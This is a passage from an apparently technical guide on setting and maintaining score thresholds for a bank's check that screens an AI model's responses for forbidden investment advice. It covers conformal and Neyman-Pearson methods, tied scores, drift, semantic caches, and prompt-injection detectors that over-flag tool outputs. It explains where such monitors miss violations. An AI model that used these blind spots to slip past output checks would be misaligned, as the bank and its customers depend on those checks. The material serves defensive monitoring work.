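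At a threshold of 0.03, the tool caught all 60 and flagged none of 2,000 ordinary prompts, whose highest score was 0.027. Ahmed and colleagues therefore suggest using 0.03 for prompts that contain typical signs of the attack, such as a claim to be doing research, and 0.25 for the rest.

The paper's figures need checking before anyone relies on a threshold of 0.03. It puts most of the DrAttack scores between 0.019 and 0.023, which would be too low for that threshold to catch. It reports 95.2% precision for the same classifier at a threshold of 0.25, so some ordinary prompts must have scored far above 0.027 in that test. It also gives two recall figures at the default threshold, 95.9% and 99.1%.

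The bank should set the lower threshold by looking at the lowest-scoring violations and checking what they have in common. If they are all pension advice, for example, adding a reference text about pensions may raise their scores enough that the bank doesn't need a wide middle band.

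## How many examples a false alarm target needs

At a threshold of 70, the bank's check flagged 10 of 1,000 ordinary responses, a false alarm rate of 1%. If the bank chose 70 to get that rate on this sample, it should expect a slightly higher rate on new responses.

The smaller the sample used to set a threshold, the more its false alarm rate on new requests tends to exceed its rate in the sample. API7's cap of two false alarms in 40 ordinary requests put each threshold just above the third-highest score. The score of a 41st request of the same kind is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 41, and it causes a false alarm if it ranks in the top three, so the expected false alarm rate is about 3/41, or 7.3%, rather than the 5% in the sample. The gap grows if the bank also uses the same responses to choose its encoder or reword its reference texts.

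Medical researchers have the same problem with questionnaires. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* concludes that choosing the cutoff that performs best in a small sample exaggerates its accuracy. Samples from one population produced different "best" cutoffs by chance. When the researchers used the same cutoff for every sample, the small samples gave accuracy estimates similar to those from the full population.

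The bank should therefore choose the threshold on one set of labelled responses and count the errors on another. Xiao's capped threshold shows why the second set is needed. It produced 15 false alarms in the test set, and choosing it to suit the first set would explain only about four of them. If the bank looks at the test results and then adjusts the threshold, it needs a new test set.

### What a small test can show

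Suppose the check flags none of n ordinary responses in the test set. If the true false alarm rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is a 95% upper bound on the true rate. With 300 responses the bound is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%.

Showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one. A check with a true rate of 0.05% would usually fail the 3,000-response test, because it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms.

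When there are some false alarms, the binomial distribution gives a range for the true rate:

| False alarms | Measured rate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 40 | 5% | 0.6% to 17% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |

The last row is the bank's result at a threshold of 80. The earlier estimate of 25.9% precision in everyday use was based on the measured false alarm rate of 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.56%, precision would be about 6%.

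Detection rates have the same uncertainty. A check that catches only 82% of close paraphrases would still have a 1 in 20 chance of catching all 15 of API7's.

These calculations assume that the responses are independent. Ten nearly identical answers about a card fee give the bank little more information than one, so it should sample across customers and subjects.

### The conformal threshold

Conformal prediction, which Sinha used to aim for a detection rate, can also limit false alarms. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the method. The bank scores n ordinary responses, called the calibration set, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target false alarm rate α, it takes the score ranked

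k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

from the bottom, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and flags every new response that scores above it. With 999 responses and a target of 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990.

The proof works by counting positions, as in the API7 example. A new ordinary response is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions around the 999 scores. Ten of those positions are above the 990th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,000, or 1%. In general the chance is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), and the formula gives the lowest k that keeps it at or below α.

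A 1% target needs at least 99 ordinary responses. With 99, k is 99, so the threshold is the highest score in the set. With 98, k is still 99, but the set has only 98 scores.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration responses and the new one is equally likely. A random sample of this month's ordinary responses is exchangeable with another ordinary response from this month, but may not be with responses from a new version of the assistant. Exchangeability also fails if staff reword the reference texts until the calibration responses score low, so the bank has to finalise the scoring method before scoring those responses.

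The guarantee covers only false alarms. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a conformal guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, although the result is then useless. In their example, a classifier screening online comments for toxicity with a false alarm target of 10% caught 70% of the toxic ones.

The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the bank could have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the distribution of the true rate for any one set. For n responses and a target rate α, if no two scores are tied, it is a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 999 responses and a 1% target, the true rate is between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine sets out of ten, and above 1% for about 46% of sets. With 99 responses, it is above 3% for about one set in 20.

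Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a calibration set of about 1,000 examples, but they illustrate this with a 10% error target, for which the true rate usually falls between 8% and 12%. The relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα), where n is the number of examples and α is the target, so a 1% target needs ten times as many examples for the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues warn that a 1% target can still produce a rate above 1.5% with 1,600 examples. By their formula, the chance is about 3%.

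### A threshold that holds with 95% confidence

A vendor that calibrates the check for hundreds of customers may be content with a false alarm rate that averages 1% across them, but a bank that will use one threshold for months probably wants to know that its own rate is below 1%.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) generated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 scores, about half from the ordinary group. For each data set, they took the obvious approach of choosing the lowest threshold with at most 5% false alarms. About half of these thresholds had a true false alarm rate above 5%. Splitting the ordinary scores into five parts and averaging the error rates across them didn't help.

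Their alternative also picks one of the sorted ordinary scores, but it allows for an unlucky sample. The score ranked k is too low if at least k of the n scores fall below the ideal threshold, which has a true false alarm rate of exactly α. Each score falls below it with probability 1 − α, so the chance that the k-th score is too low is

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n,

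where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n scores. The bank takes the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, its accepted risk of exceeding the target. For 95% confidence, δ is 5%.

Even a threshold set at the highest of the n scores is too low with probability (1 − α)^n. To keep this probability at or below δ, n must be at least log δ / log(1 − α), which rounds up to 299 for a 1% target at 95% confidence. This agrees with the 3/n rule, since 3/299 is about 1%.

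| | Conformal | Neyman-Pearson, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest ordinary responses for a 5% target | 19 | 59 |
| Fewest for a 1% target | 99 | 299 |
| Fewest for a 0.1% target | 999 | 2,995 |
| Score chosen from 999 at a 1% target | 990th | 995th |
| Average true false alarm rate | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the true rate is above 1% | 46% | 3% |

The last three rows use the same 999 responses. The extra confidence comes from a higher threshold, which roughly halves the average false alarm rate but also misses more violations. With API7's 40 requests and 5% target, the conformal rule would have allowed one refusal instead of two. The Neyman-Pearson rule couldn't have produced a threshold, because it needs at least 59 requests.

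Both rules assume that the bank fixes its target in advance. If it wants to choose the target after seeing the results, or use several thresholds, it needs a bound that covers all thresholds at once, such as the one from Bates and colleagues. In their example with 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, a threshold with a nominal false alarm rate of 2.5% has an upper bound of about 3.8%.

### ConformalGuard

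In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared conformal thresholds with more common methods. They screened emails for phishing and spam, not LLM responses, and their scores were estimated probabilities of phishing rather than similarity scores. The scores came from BERT, an older language model they trained on 26,202 emails, and from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they only prompted.

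The conformal method used 2,000 legitimate emails to set its threshold. The three alternatives used a separate validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails. One put a threshold directly on the scores. The other two first transformed the scores, either by isotonic regression or by temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant. The test set had 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted emails, and the target was a 1% false alarm rate:

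| Scorer | Method | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Direct threshold or temperature scaling | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT | Isotonic regression | 1.3% | 99.7% |
| BERT | Conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude | Any of the three alternatives | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Any of the three alternatives | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

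Only the conformal thresholds met the target with every scorer. Meeting it lowered detection by about six points with Claude and by 32 points with GPT-4o. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o as a scorer for a 1% target.

Sampling error can't explain Claude's 4.0%. With 1,705 legitimate emails, a threshold chosen for a 1% false alarm rate should usually have a true rate within about half a point of that. More likely, many emails had exactly the same score, and the alternatives flagged every email whose score equaled the threshold. If so, a direct threshold that counted ties correctly would have done about as well as the conformal one. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that a direct threshold chosen with the test labels could match the conformal result exactly.

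The researchers also tested thresholds on legitimate emails from a different source than the calibration emails. They set BERT's threshold on emails from the company Enron and tested it on 801 from another public collection, SpamAssassin. The false alarm rate was 2.1%, compared with 1.1% on the same 801 emails when the calibration emails also came from SpamAssassin. GPT-4o's rate was 1.7% when it was calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron. Claude's rate stayed below 1% in both directions. The guarantee didn't cover the cross-source tests, because emails from two sources aren't exchangeable.

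### Tied scores

LLM ratings cluster on a few values, which limits the false alarm rates the bank can choose from. Suppose a judge rates 4% of ordinary responses exactly 75 and 0.5% above 75. A threshold of 75 gives a false alarm rate of 4.5%, and any higher threshold gives at most 0.5%, so the bank can't choose a rate in between.

With a 1% target and a large calibration set, the conformal rule will almost certainly set the threshold at 75 and flag only responses that score above it. The false alarm rate is then 0.5%, which meets the target, but the rule misses every violation rated 75. If a product flags scores at or above its threshold, the threshold needs to be 76 here, because 75 would raise the false alarm rate to 4.5%.

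ConformalGuard shows the same jumps. Claude gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, while BERT gave 1,176. Each cell in this table gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate, for conformal thresholds:

| Target | BERT | Claude | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.8%, 0.1% | 4.0%, 0.0% | 56.4%, 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 99.2%, 0.3% | 72.9%, 0.2% | 56.4%, 0.1% |
| 1% | 99.5%, 0.6% | 87.5%, 0.8% | 56.4%, 0.1% |
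| 5% | 99.9%, 5.2% | 87.5%, 0.8% | 88.7%, 1.5% |
| 10% | 100%, 9.7% | 97.0%, 6.0% | 95.3%, 6.7% |

For GPT-4o, the next threshold down catches 88.7% of unwanted emails with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. An operator that could accept that rate instead of its 1% target would catch 32 percentage points more of them, so it helps to list the available thresholds before choosing a target.

Averaging several ratings produces more distinct scores. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with random sampling and compared one run with the average of three. The number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105. At a 1% false alarm target, detection rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the actual false alarm rate stayed at about 0.5%.

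The bank could also break ties at random. In the example with the score of 75, it would flag every response above 75 and one in eight of those at 75, which makes 1% in total. Random tie-breaking raised GPT-4o's detection rate to 80.0% in the email test, with a false alarm rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions depended on the random draw, so the check could block a response today and pass an identical one tomorrow. Breaking ties with a second score, such as a cosine, would avoid that, as long as the bank decides how to combine the scores before calibrating.

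### Limiting missed violations

The conformal method can also limit missed violations instead of false alarms. The bank sorts the scores of n disallowed responses from lowest to highest, takes the score at rank (n + 1)α, rounded down, and flags every response that scores at or above it. The chance that a new violation scores lower and gets through is then at most α, again averaged over calibration sets.

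The bank has 200 violations and a 5% limit on misses. Since 201 × 0.05 is 10.05, the threshold is the tenth-lowest violation score. In the invented sample, that score is just below 50, where the false alarm rate is at least 12%. Keeping false alarms to about 1% required a threshold of about 70, so no single threshold meets both limits. The bank could use the two thresholds as the ends of a middle band.

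Sinha used this version to set thresholds for catching hallucinations but rounded the rank up. This makes little difference with about 600 examples. With ten examples and a 5% limit, rounding up selects the lowest score, and the chance of a miss is 1/11, or 9%, which is above the limit. Rounding down gives a rank of zero, so the bank would have to flag everything, because ten examples are too few to guarantee a 5% limit otherwise.

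The Neyman-Pearson rule can limit misses too. Tong and colleagues applied it to forecasts of state-led mass killings, with only 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. For their best classifier, they suggest a 20% limit on missed onsets, at 90% confidence, if users can accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases. A bank with 60 known violations will probably need similarly loose limits unless its scores separate violations from other responses very well.

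### Mislabelled responses

Unnoticed violations in the ordinary set push the threshold up. Suppose five of the 999 calibration responses are actually investment advice and have the five highest scores. The 990th score then ranks 990th among the 994 truly ordinary responses, so the expected false alarm rate is 0.5% instead of 1%. The bank still meets its target but misses more violations than necessary.

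Using a random sample without reading it can be much worse. If 2% of responses are violations, a sample of 999 contains about 20. Even if every violation outscored every ordinary response, a threshold at the 990th-lowest score would fall in the middle of the violations' scores, and the check would miss about half of them.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proposes checking only the calibration examples with the highest scores and removing those that turn out to be violations. The false alarm guarantee holds approximately if the number checked is at most α(n + 1), which is ten for this bank. Reading ten responses takes a few minutes but can't remove 20 violations, so the threshold could remain too high. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) instead adjusts the Neyman-Pearson rule for label errors, which sets the threshold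 at a lower-ranked score.

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous for a false alarm target. If staff mistake the five highest-scoring refusals for advice and leave them out of the ordinary set, the threshold falls and the expected false alarm rate rises to 1.4%. Staff are most likely to mislabel these refusals, because they repeat the forbidden sentence. A second person should therefore check the labels of high-scoring responses in both groups.

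### When violations are rare

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the bank would have to read about 200,000 random responses to find 200 violations. At 30 seconds each, that is roughly 1,700 hours.

Reading only high-scoring responses saves time but hides the violations with low scores. In the invented sample, 170 of the 200 violations score at least 60. Staff who read only responses scoring 60 or more would find those 170 and conclude that a threshold of 60 catches every violation.

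The bank can look for misses by reading a random sample of the responses that pass, but the sample has to be very large. At a threshold of 60, about 959,000 of the million responses pass. If staff read 3,000 of these and find no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is still 0.1%, or about 960 missed violations. The check catches 850, so the detection rate could be as low as 47%.

Writing violations or asking an LLM to generate them is faster than collecting real ones, but if the artificial violations score higher, calibrating on them sets the threshold too high. Sinha needed a threshold of 0.474 to catch 95% of the answers swapped between questions, but 0.060 to catch 95% of ChatGPT's real errors. If the scores of ChatGPT's errors are roughly normally distributed, a threshold of 0.474 would catch only about 16% of them. The two datasets also differ in their questions and documents,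 so the artificial answers may not account for the whole gap.

Synthetic examples are still useful for finding gaps in the reference texts. The bank should keep them apart from real violations when it estimates detection rates, and report a separate rate for each.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods meant to work without examples of violations. They learn what safe inputs look like in an LLM's internal activations and flag unusual ones. Across six models, the two methods reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples. Both methods need access to the activations, which a bank that rents its model through an online service usually doesn't have.

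## Keeping a threshold valid across reference texts, models and traffic

When a bank chooses a threshold from labelled responses, it does so for one list of reference texts, one encoder and one period of traffic. Even if none of those change, a single threshold may not suit every reference. In the earlier example with four references, the refusal scored 84 against the one about buying shares, while no ordinary response scored above 58 against the one about borrowing to invest. A threshold of 85 for both references would pass the refusal but also pass advice to borrow that scores 75, while a threshold of 65 would flag both responses. Setting the threshold at 85 for shares and 65 for borrowing would pass the refusal and flag the advice.

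### A separate threshold for each stored question

The best-studied case of separate thresholds is the semantic cache, which saves calls to an LLM by reusing its answers. If a customer asks "What is the capital of Canada?" and the cache holds an answer to "Which city is Canada's capital?", the cache can return that answer. Most caches reuse an answer whenever the two questions' similarity reaches one fixed threshold.

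*vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) examined this rule on 45,000 prompts and found that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect reuses overlapped heavily, and that the best threshold varied a lot from one stored question to another. The paper's own cache, also called vCache, therefore uses past results to model each stored question separately. Whenever it calls the LLM for a new question, it checks whether the new answer matches the one stored with the most similar question, and records the result with the similarity score s. It then fits a logistic curve to the results for that stored question, much as the bank did to estimate the probability of a violation. The curve gives the probability that the stored answer is correct, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(s − t))), where t is the similarity at which p reaches 0.5 and g is the steepness.

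The operator sets a limit on wrong answers, say 2%. If a cached answer is correct with probability p and the cache reuses it with probability r, the chance of a wrong answer is r(1 − p), so r can be at most 0.02/(1 − p). When p is 0.98 or more, the cache can always reuse the answer. When p is 0.9, it can reuse the answer one time in five and calls the LLM otherwise.

A curve fitted to a few results may put t too low, so vCache uses a higher value from the top of a confidence range. Suppose t is 0.90, g is 50 and a new question has a similarity of 0.96. Then p is 0.95 and the cache could reuse the answer 42% of the time. If the 95% confidence range for t reaches 0.93, p falls to 0.82. vCache also multiplies p by 0.95 to account for the chance that t is even higher, and the reuse rate drops to 9%. vCache tries many confidence levels and keeps the one that allows the most reuse.

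Schroeder and colleagues compared several rules on 60,000 chatbot questions. Wrong answers are a share of all questions here, not just of those the cache answered:

| Rule | Wrong answers | Answered from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold of 0.99 | 2.5% | 37% |
| One fixed threshold of 0.97 | 5.2% | 67% |
| One learned curve for all stored questions, 3% limit | 2.5% | 26% |
| A threshold for each stored question, no cautious bound | 2.6% | 70% |
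| vCache, 5% limit | 2.0% | 54% |
| vCache, 2% limit | 0.5% | 41% |

At an error rate of about 2.5%, separate thresholds nearly doubled the share of questions the cache could answer. The cautious bound loses some of that gain to keep the error rate under the limit. The guarantee assumes that questions keep arriving independently from the same distribution and that the logistic curve has the right shape. The researchers checked the shape for individual stored questions by plotting the two with the most results, which had only 42 and 33.

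### The unused error allowance

vCache's caution may be excessive. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, ran it on three public sets of questions in random order and found that its error rate was only 12% to 55% of the limit. One reason is that vCache reuses nothing from a stored question until it has at least four results for it, and 33% to 64% of its decisions involved questions with fewer. The other is that it applies the limit to every question separately, so a very safe reuse can't make up for a slightly risky one.

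Their alternative, Surplus, pools results from paraphrases of the same question. It ranks possible reuses by risk and accepts the safest first, as long as the estimated error rate of the whole stream stays under the limit. With a 1% limit on the chatbot questions, Surplus answered 25.5% of them from the cache with an error rate of 0.52%, while vCache answered 16.4% with an error rate of 0.12%. Over all three sets, Surplus reused 40% more answers.

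Either limit is only as reliable as the labels behind it. vCache counts a reused answer as correct if it agrees with what the LLM would have said. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a reimplementation of vCache with an LLM that was right only 8% to 38% of the time, and found that 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong. Similarly, a bank that takes its labels from an LLM judge would control how often its check disagrees with the judge, not how often the check is wrong about the policy.

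*MVR-cache* (Noshad, Zheng and Wu, 2026) describes a third cache, which keeps vCache's rule but changes the score. It splits both questions into segments, finds the best match for each segment in the other question, and averages the results in both directions. This raised the share of reused answers by up to 37%. The average suits a cache, where both questions should mean the same thing, but not a screen. If one of ten sentences in a response matches a one-sentence reference exactly and the other nine score 20, matching from the reference's side gives 100, which is the score the bank would want. Matching from the response's side gives 28, and the average of the two is 64.

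### What the bank can copy from a cache

Separate thresholds also work for screening, but the bank has to compare each score with its own threshold. Suppose a response scores 80 against the shares reference, which has a threshold of 85, and 70 against the borrowing reference, which has a threshold of 65. The check should flag the response because it exceeds the borrowing threshold, even though the shares reference is closer. A product that allows only one threshold per list would need a separate list for each reference.

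The bank can set these thresholds by dividing its false alarm limit among the references. If four references may each flag at most 0.25% of ordinary responses, the total can't exceed 1%. The conformal rule then needs at least 399 ordinary responses. With 100 references at 0.01% each, it needs at least 9,999. Violations would be even scarcer, since 200 of them spread over 100 references give only two each. It is therefore better to pool paraphrases, as Surplus does, and set one threshold per subject, such as shares, pensions or borrowing.

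The learning method doesn't carry over as well to screening. When a cache finds no close enough match, it calls the LLM, which is safe and also produces a new label. When a screen finds no close match, it lets the response through, and usually nobody finds out whether that was right. The bank gets labels for the responses it flags, if staff read them, but all its misses are among the responses it passes.

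Caches have a milder version of this problem, because their errors are among the answers they reuse. Surplus randomly picks 20% of the answers it would have reused and calls the LLM anyway. For each wrong answer it finds this way, it estimates that it served four others. This estimate is right on average even if the questions change, because that requires only random sampling. A bank can sample its passed responses in the same way, but it has to read far more of them because violations are much rarer than wrong cache answers.

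### Changes that make a threshold out of date

If the bank changes its encoder, judge, rubric or references, its staff's labels remain valid, because they record whether each response gave investment advice, which doesn't depend on how the response is scored. The bank only has to score the stored responses again. If the assistant or its customers change, the old responses no longer represent new ones, and staff have to label a fresh sample.

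| Change | Effect on the old threshold | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder or judge version | Scores move to a different range | Rescore stored responses |
| New rubric for the judge | Ratings for the same texts can move by tens of points | Rescore stored responses |
| References added or removed | Both error rates can change | Rescore stored responses |
| Responses in another language | Violations may score lower | Add references in that language, label new responses |
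| New version of the assistant | Length, format and style of refusal may change | Label new responses |
| New products or customers | Ordinary responses may come closer to the references | Label new responses |

Changing the encoder can make a threshold useless. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) describes a cache with a threshold of 0.55 for the encoder MiniLM, which gives random pairs of questions a cosine near 0. With gte-base, random pairs average between 0.69 and 0.76, so almost any pair would pass the same threshold. For MiniLM, 0.55 was about the median similarity between a question and its nearest neighbour, so the researchers used the corresponding median for gte-base, 0.85, as the new threshold.

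A bank can also choose a threshold for a new encoder without labels. If the old threshold flagged 4% of responses, the bank can score the same responses with the new encoder and set the threshold at the score that 4% of them reach. This keeps the number of flags the same, but the detection rate can change, since a worse encoder would flag more refusals and fewer violations. The new threshold is a starting point for a test on labelled responses.

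The bank should also re-encode all its references at the same time. *RELAY* (2026) measured the effect of replacing embeddings gradually in image search. In one upgrade, the right image ranked first for 59.7% of captions before the change and 69.2% once every embedding had been replaced, but the share fell as low as 36.6% while old and new embeddings were mixed. Calibrating the two sets of scores kept it at 59.0% or more, so most of the drop came from incompatible scales. Unlike a large image collection, a bank's list of references doesn't take long to re-encode.

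A fixed threshold can also become less reliable as the reference list grows. Schroeder and colleagues found that its error rate rose as caches added questions. Even with a threshold of 0.99, the cache answered 1.7% of queries wrongly after 150,000 web searches. With more stored questions, a new one is more likely to be very close to one that needs a different answer.

A change in traffic can do more damage to a threshold's validity than a change in reference texts or models. Cui and colleagues set a conformal threshold on the first 10% of a stream of prompts and then kept it fixed. When the prompts arrived sorted by category, the error rate ended between 11.4% and 12.5%, although the limit was 1%. Sorted prompts are an extreme case of traffic that isn't exchangeable with the calibration set. A milder case would occur if a bank started selling share-dealing accounts and many ordinary responses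 then mentioned shares.

### A detector that worked on web pages

Prompt-injection detectors show how much false alarm rates can change when only the kind of text changes. These detectors are trained classifiers, not similarity scores, and they screen what an AI agent reads rather than what it writes. An attacker may hide instructions in the text that an agent gets from a tool, such as a calendar or a payment system, and the detector tries to catch that text before the agent acts on it.

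Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on tool outputs from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. To get harmless outputs, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task with no attack present, so every flag was a false alarm. One widely used kind of detector, ProtectAI v2, gave these results at its default threshold:

| Text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.5% |
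| Business emails | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo tool outputs | 30.1% |
| τ-bench tool outputs | 66.9% |

A team that tested this detector on web pages would have expected almost no false alarms. But an agent that stops whenever the detector flags something would have stopped during 69% of AgentDojo tasks and 80% of τ-bench tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message saying only that a password had been updated.

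Formatting explains part of this. When Liu removed tables, badges, links and other markup from software documentation, ProtectAI v2's false alarm rate fell from 9.8% to 4.2%, and PIGuard's from 24.6% to 5.6%. A bank should therefore retest its check if the assistant starts to answer in tables or bullet points, even if the content stays the same.

Both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 avoided this failure, flagging at most 0.6% of the harmless outputs on either benchmark. Detectors with many false alarms on one agent benchmark also tended to have many on the other (rank correlation 0.67), but the detectors' rankings by detection rate were much less consistent (0.28). A similarity check has no learned boundary between safe and unsafe text, so its false-alarm and detection rates could change by more or less than these detectors' rates did. The bank still has the same reason to test the check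 on its own responses, because an encoder can also give higher scores to one format than another.

### Recording scores before blocking

If the bank follows Kong's advice and starts in a monitor mode that blocks nothing, it also needs to log the scores of responses that pass. *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* points out that a log of only would-be blocks can mislead, because it is empty both when the threshold is just above every score and when the check never ran. API7's software therefore logs a score for each request it screens, along with the threshold, the encoder and the position of the closest example in the list.

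The second possibility does occur. Before version 1.0.0, API7's dashboard showed some policies with a blank threshold as active, although the gateway couldn't load them, so they screened nothing. Embedding calls can also time out, and some settings then let the traffic through without a score. The bank can catch such failures by regularly sending an exact copy of a reference through the check and confirming that it scores about 100.

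The bank should record a few more things with each score:

- the exact version of the encoder or judge, and of the rubric
- the version of the reference list, since the fifth example may be a different sentence after an edit
- the version of the assistant
- the length and language of the response

API7's log doesn't contain the screened text. The bank has to store the responses separately and link them to the log if staff are to label them later or score them again with a new encoder.

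### Why flagged responses can't reveal the misses

Suppose the check flags 40,810 of a million responses, and staff read them all and find 850 violations. The precision is 2.1%. The detection rate is 85% if the check missed another 150 violations, but 15% if it missed 5,000. Staff can't determine the detection rate from the flagged responses alone, because those are the same in both cases.

The bank therefore has to sample the responses that pass, but it would find few violations by sampling them uniformly at random. In the running example with a threshold of 60, a sample of 10,000 passing responses would contain, on average, only one or two of the 150 missed violations.

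The bank could instead read 5,000 of the 80,000 responses that score between 50 and 60, and 5,000 of the 879,000 that score lower. It would then expect to find six or seven violations. To estimate the total number of misses, it would have to count each violation from the higher range as 16 and each from the lower range as about 176. The estimate would still be rough, because even if the bank found no violations in the lower range, there could be more than 500 there. But the six or seven it finds may show which kinds of advice the references don't cover.

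An LLM judge can read more of the responses just below the threshold. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache from Apple that does this in the background. If a stored answer falls just short of the threshold, the cache treats it as a miss, and a judge checks the answer later. If the judge accepts it, the cache can use it the next time. The judge agreed with people on 99 of 100 such cases, though with a sample that small the true rate of disagreement could be about 5%.

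In a bank, a background judge wouldn't delay responses, but it couldn't stop a violation that a customer had already read. It could find new wordings to add to the references, though staff would need to confirm them, since at a prevalence this low even a 5% false alarm rate would produce false alarms that far outnumber the real violations. Staff would still need the random sample, because the judge isn't run on responses that score far below the threshold.

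### Comparing scores over time

Once the check is running, the bank can compare the distribution of scores from week to week. If the assistant writes 10,000 responses a week and the check normally flags 4.1% of them, chance alone will usually keep the number of flags between about 370 and 450. A week with 520 flags means something has changed. The log should help staff find the cause, for example if most of the extra flags involve one reference or started on the day of an update. Staff still have to read some of the flagged responses to tell whether customers are getting more bad advice or the assistant has just begun to word its refusals differently.

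This comparison detects new false alarms well but can barely detect new misses. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the 10,000 responses contain about ten violations, of which the check flags eight or nine. If the check began missing all of them, the number of flags would fall from about 408 to 400, a drop too small to notice.

The bank therefore also needs a fixed set of labelled violations to rescore after every change to the encoder, judge, rubric or references. It should also rescore them on a regular schedule, because a vendor may update a rented model without announcing it. The same encoder should give the same text almost exactly the same score each time, so any clear shift in scores means the model has changed. A judge's ratings vary between calls, so the bank has to compare their averages.

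A fixed set can't represent violations that a new version of the assistant has only begun to write. The bank needs recent labels to cover them, but it can't discard old labels as quickly as a cache can. Surplus gives most weight to its latest 3,000 decisions, and 3,000 of the bank's responses would contain about three violations. It makes more sense to replace ordinary responses often, since they are plentiful and the false alarm rate depends on them, and to keep violations longer, recording which version of the assistant wrote each one.

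Before changing the check, the bank can run the old and new versions on the same responses for a while and let only the old one block. Staff can then concentrate on the responses where the two disagree, which will show whether the new version catches the same violations with fewer false alarms. If it does, the bank can switch. If the assistant itself is changing, the bank can run the new assistant on stored customer questions and label a sample of its answers before customers use it.
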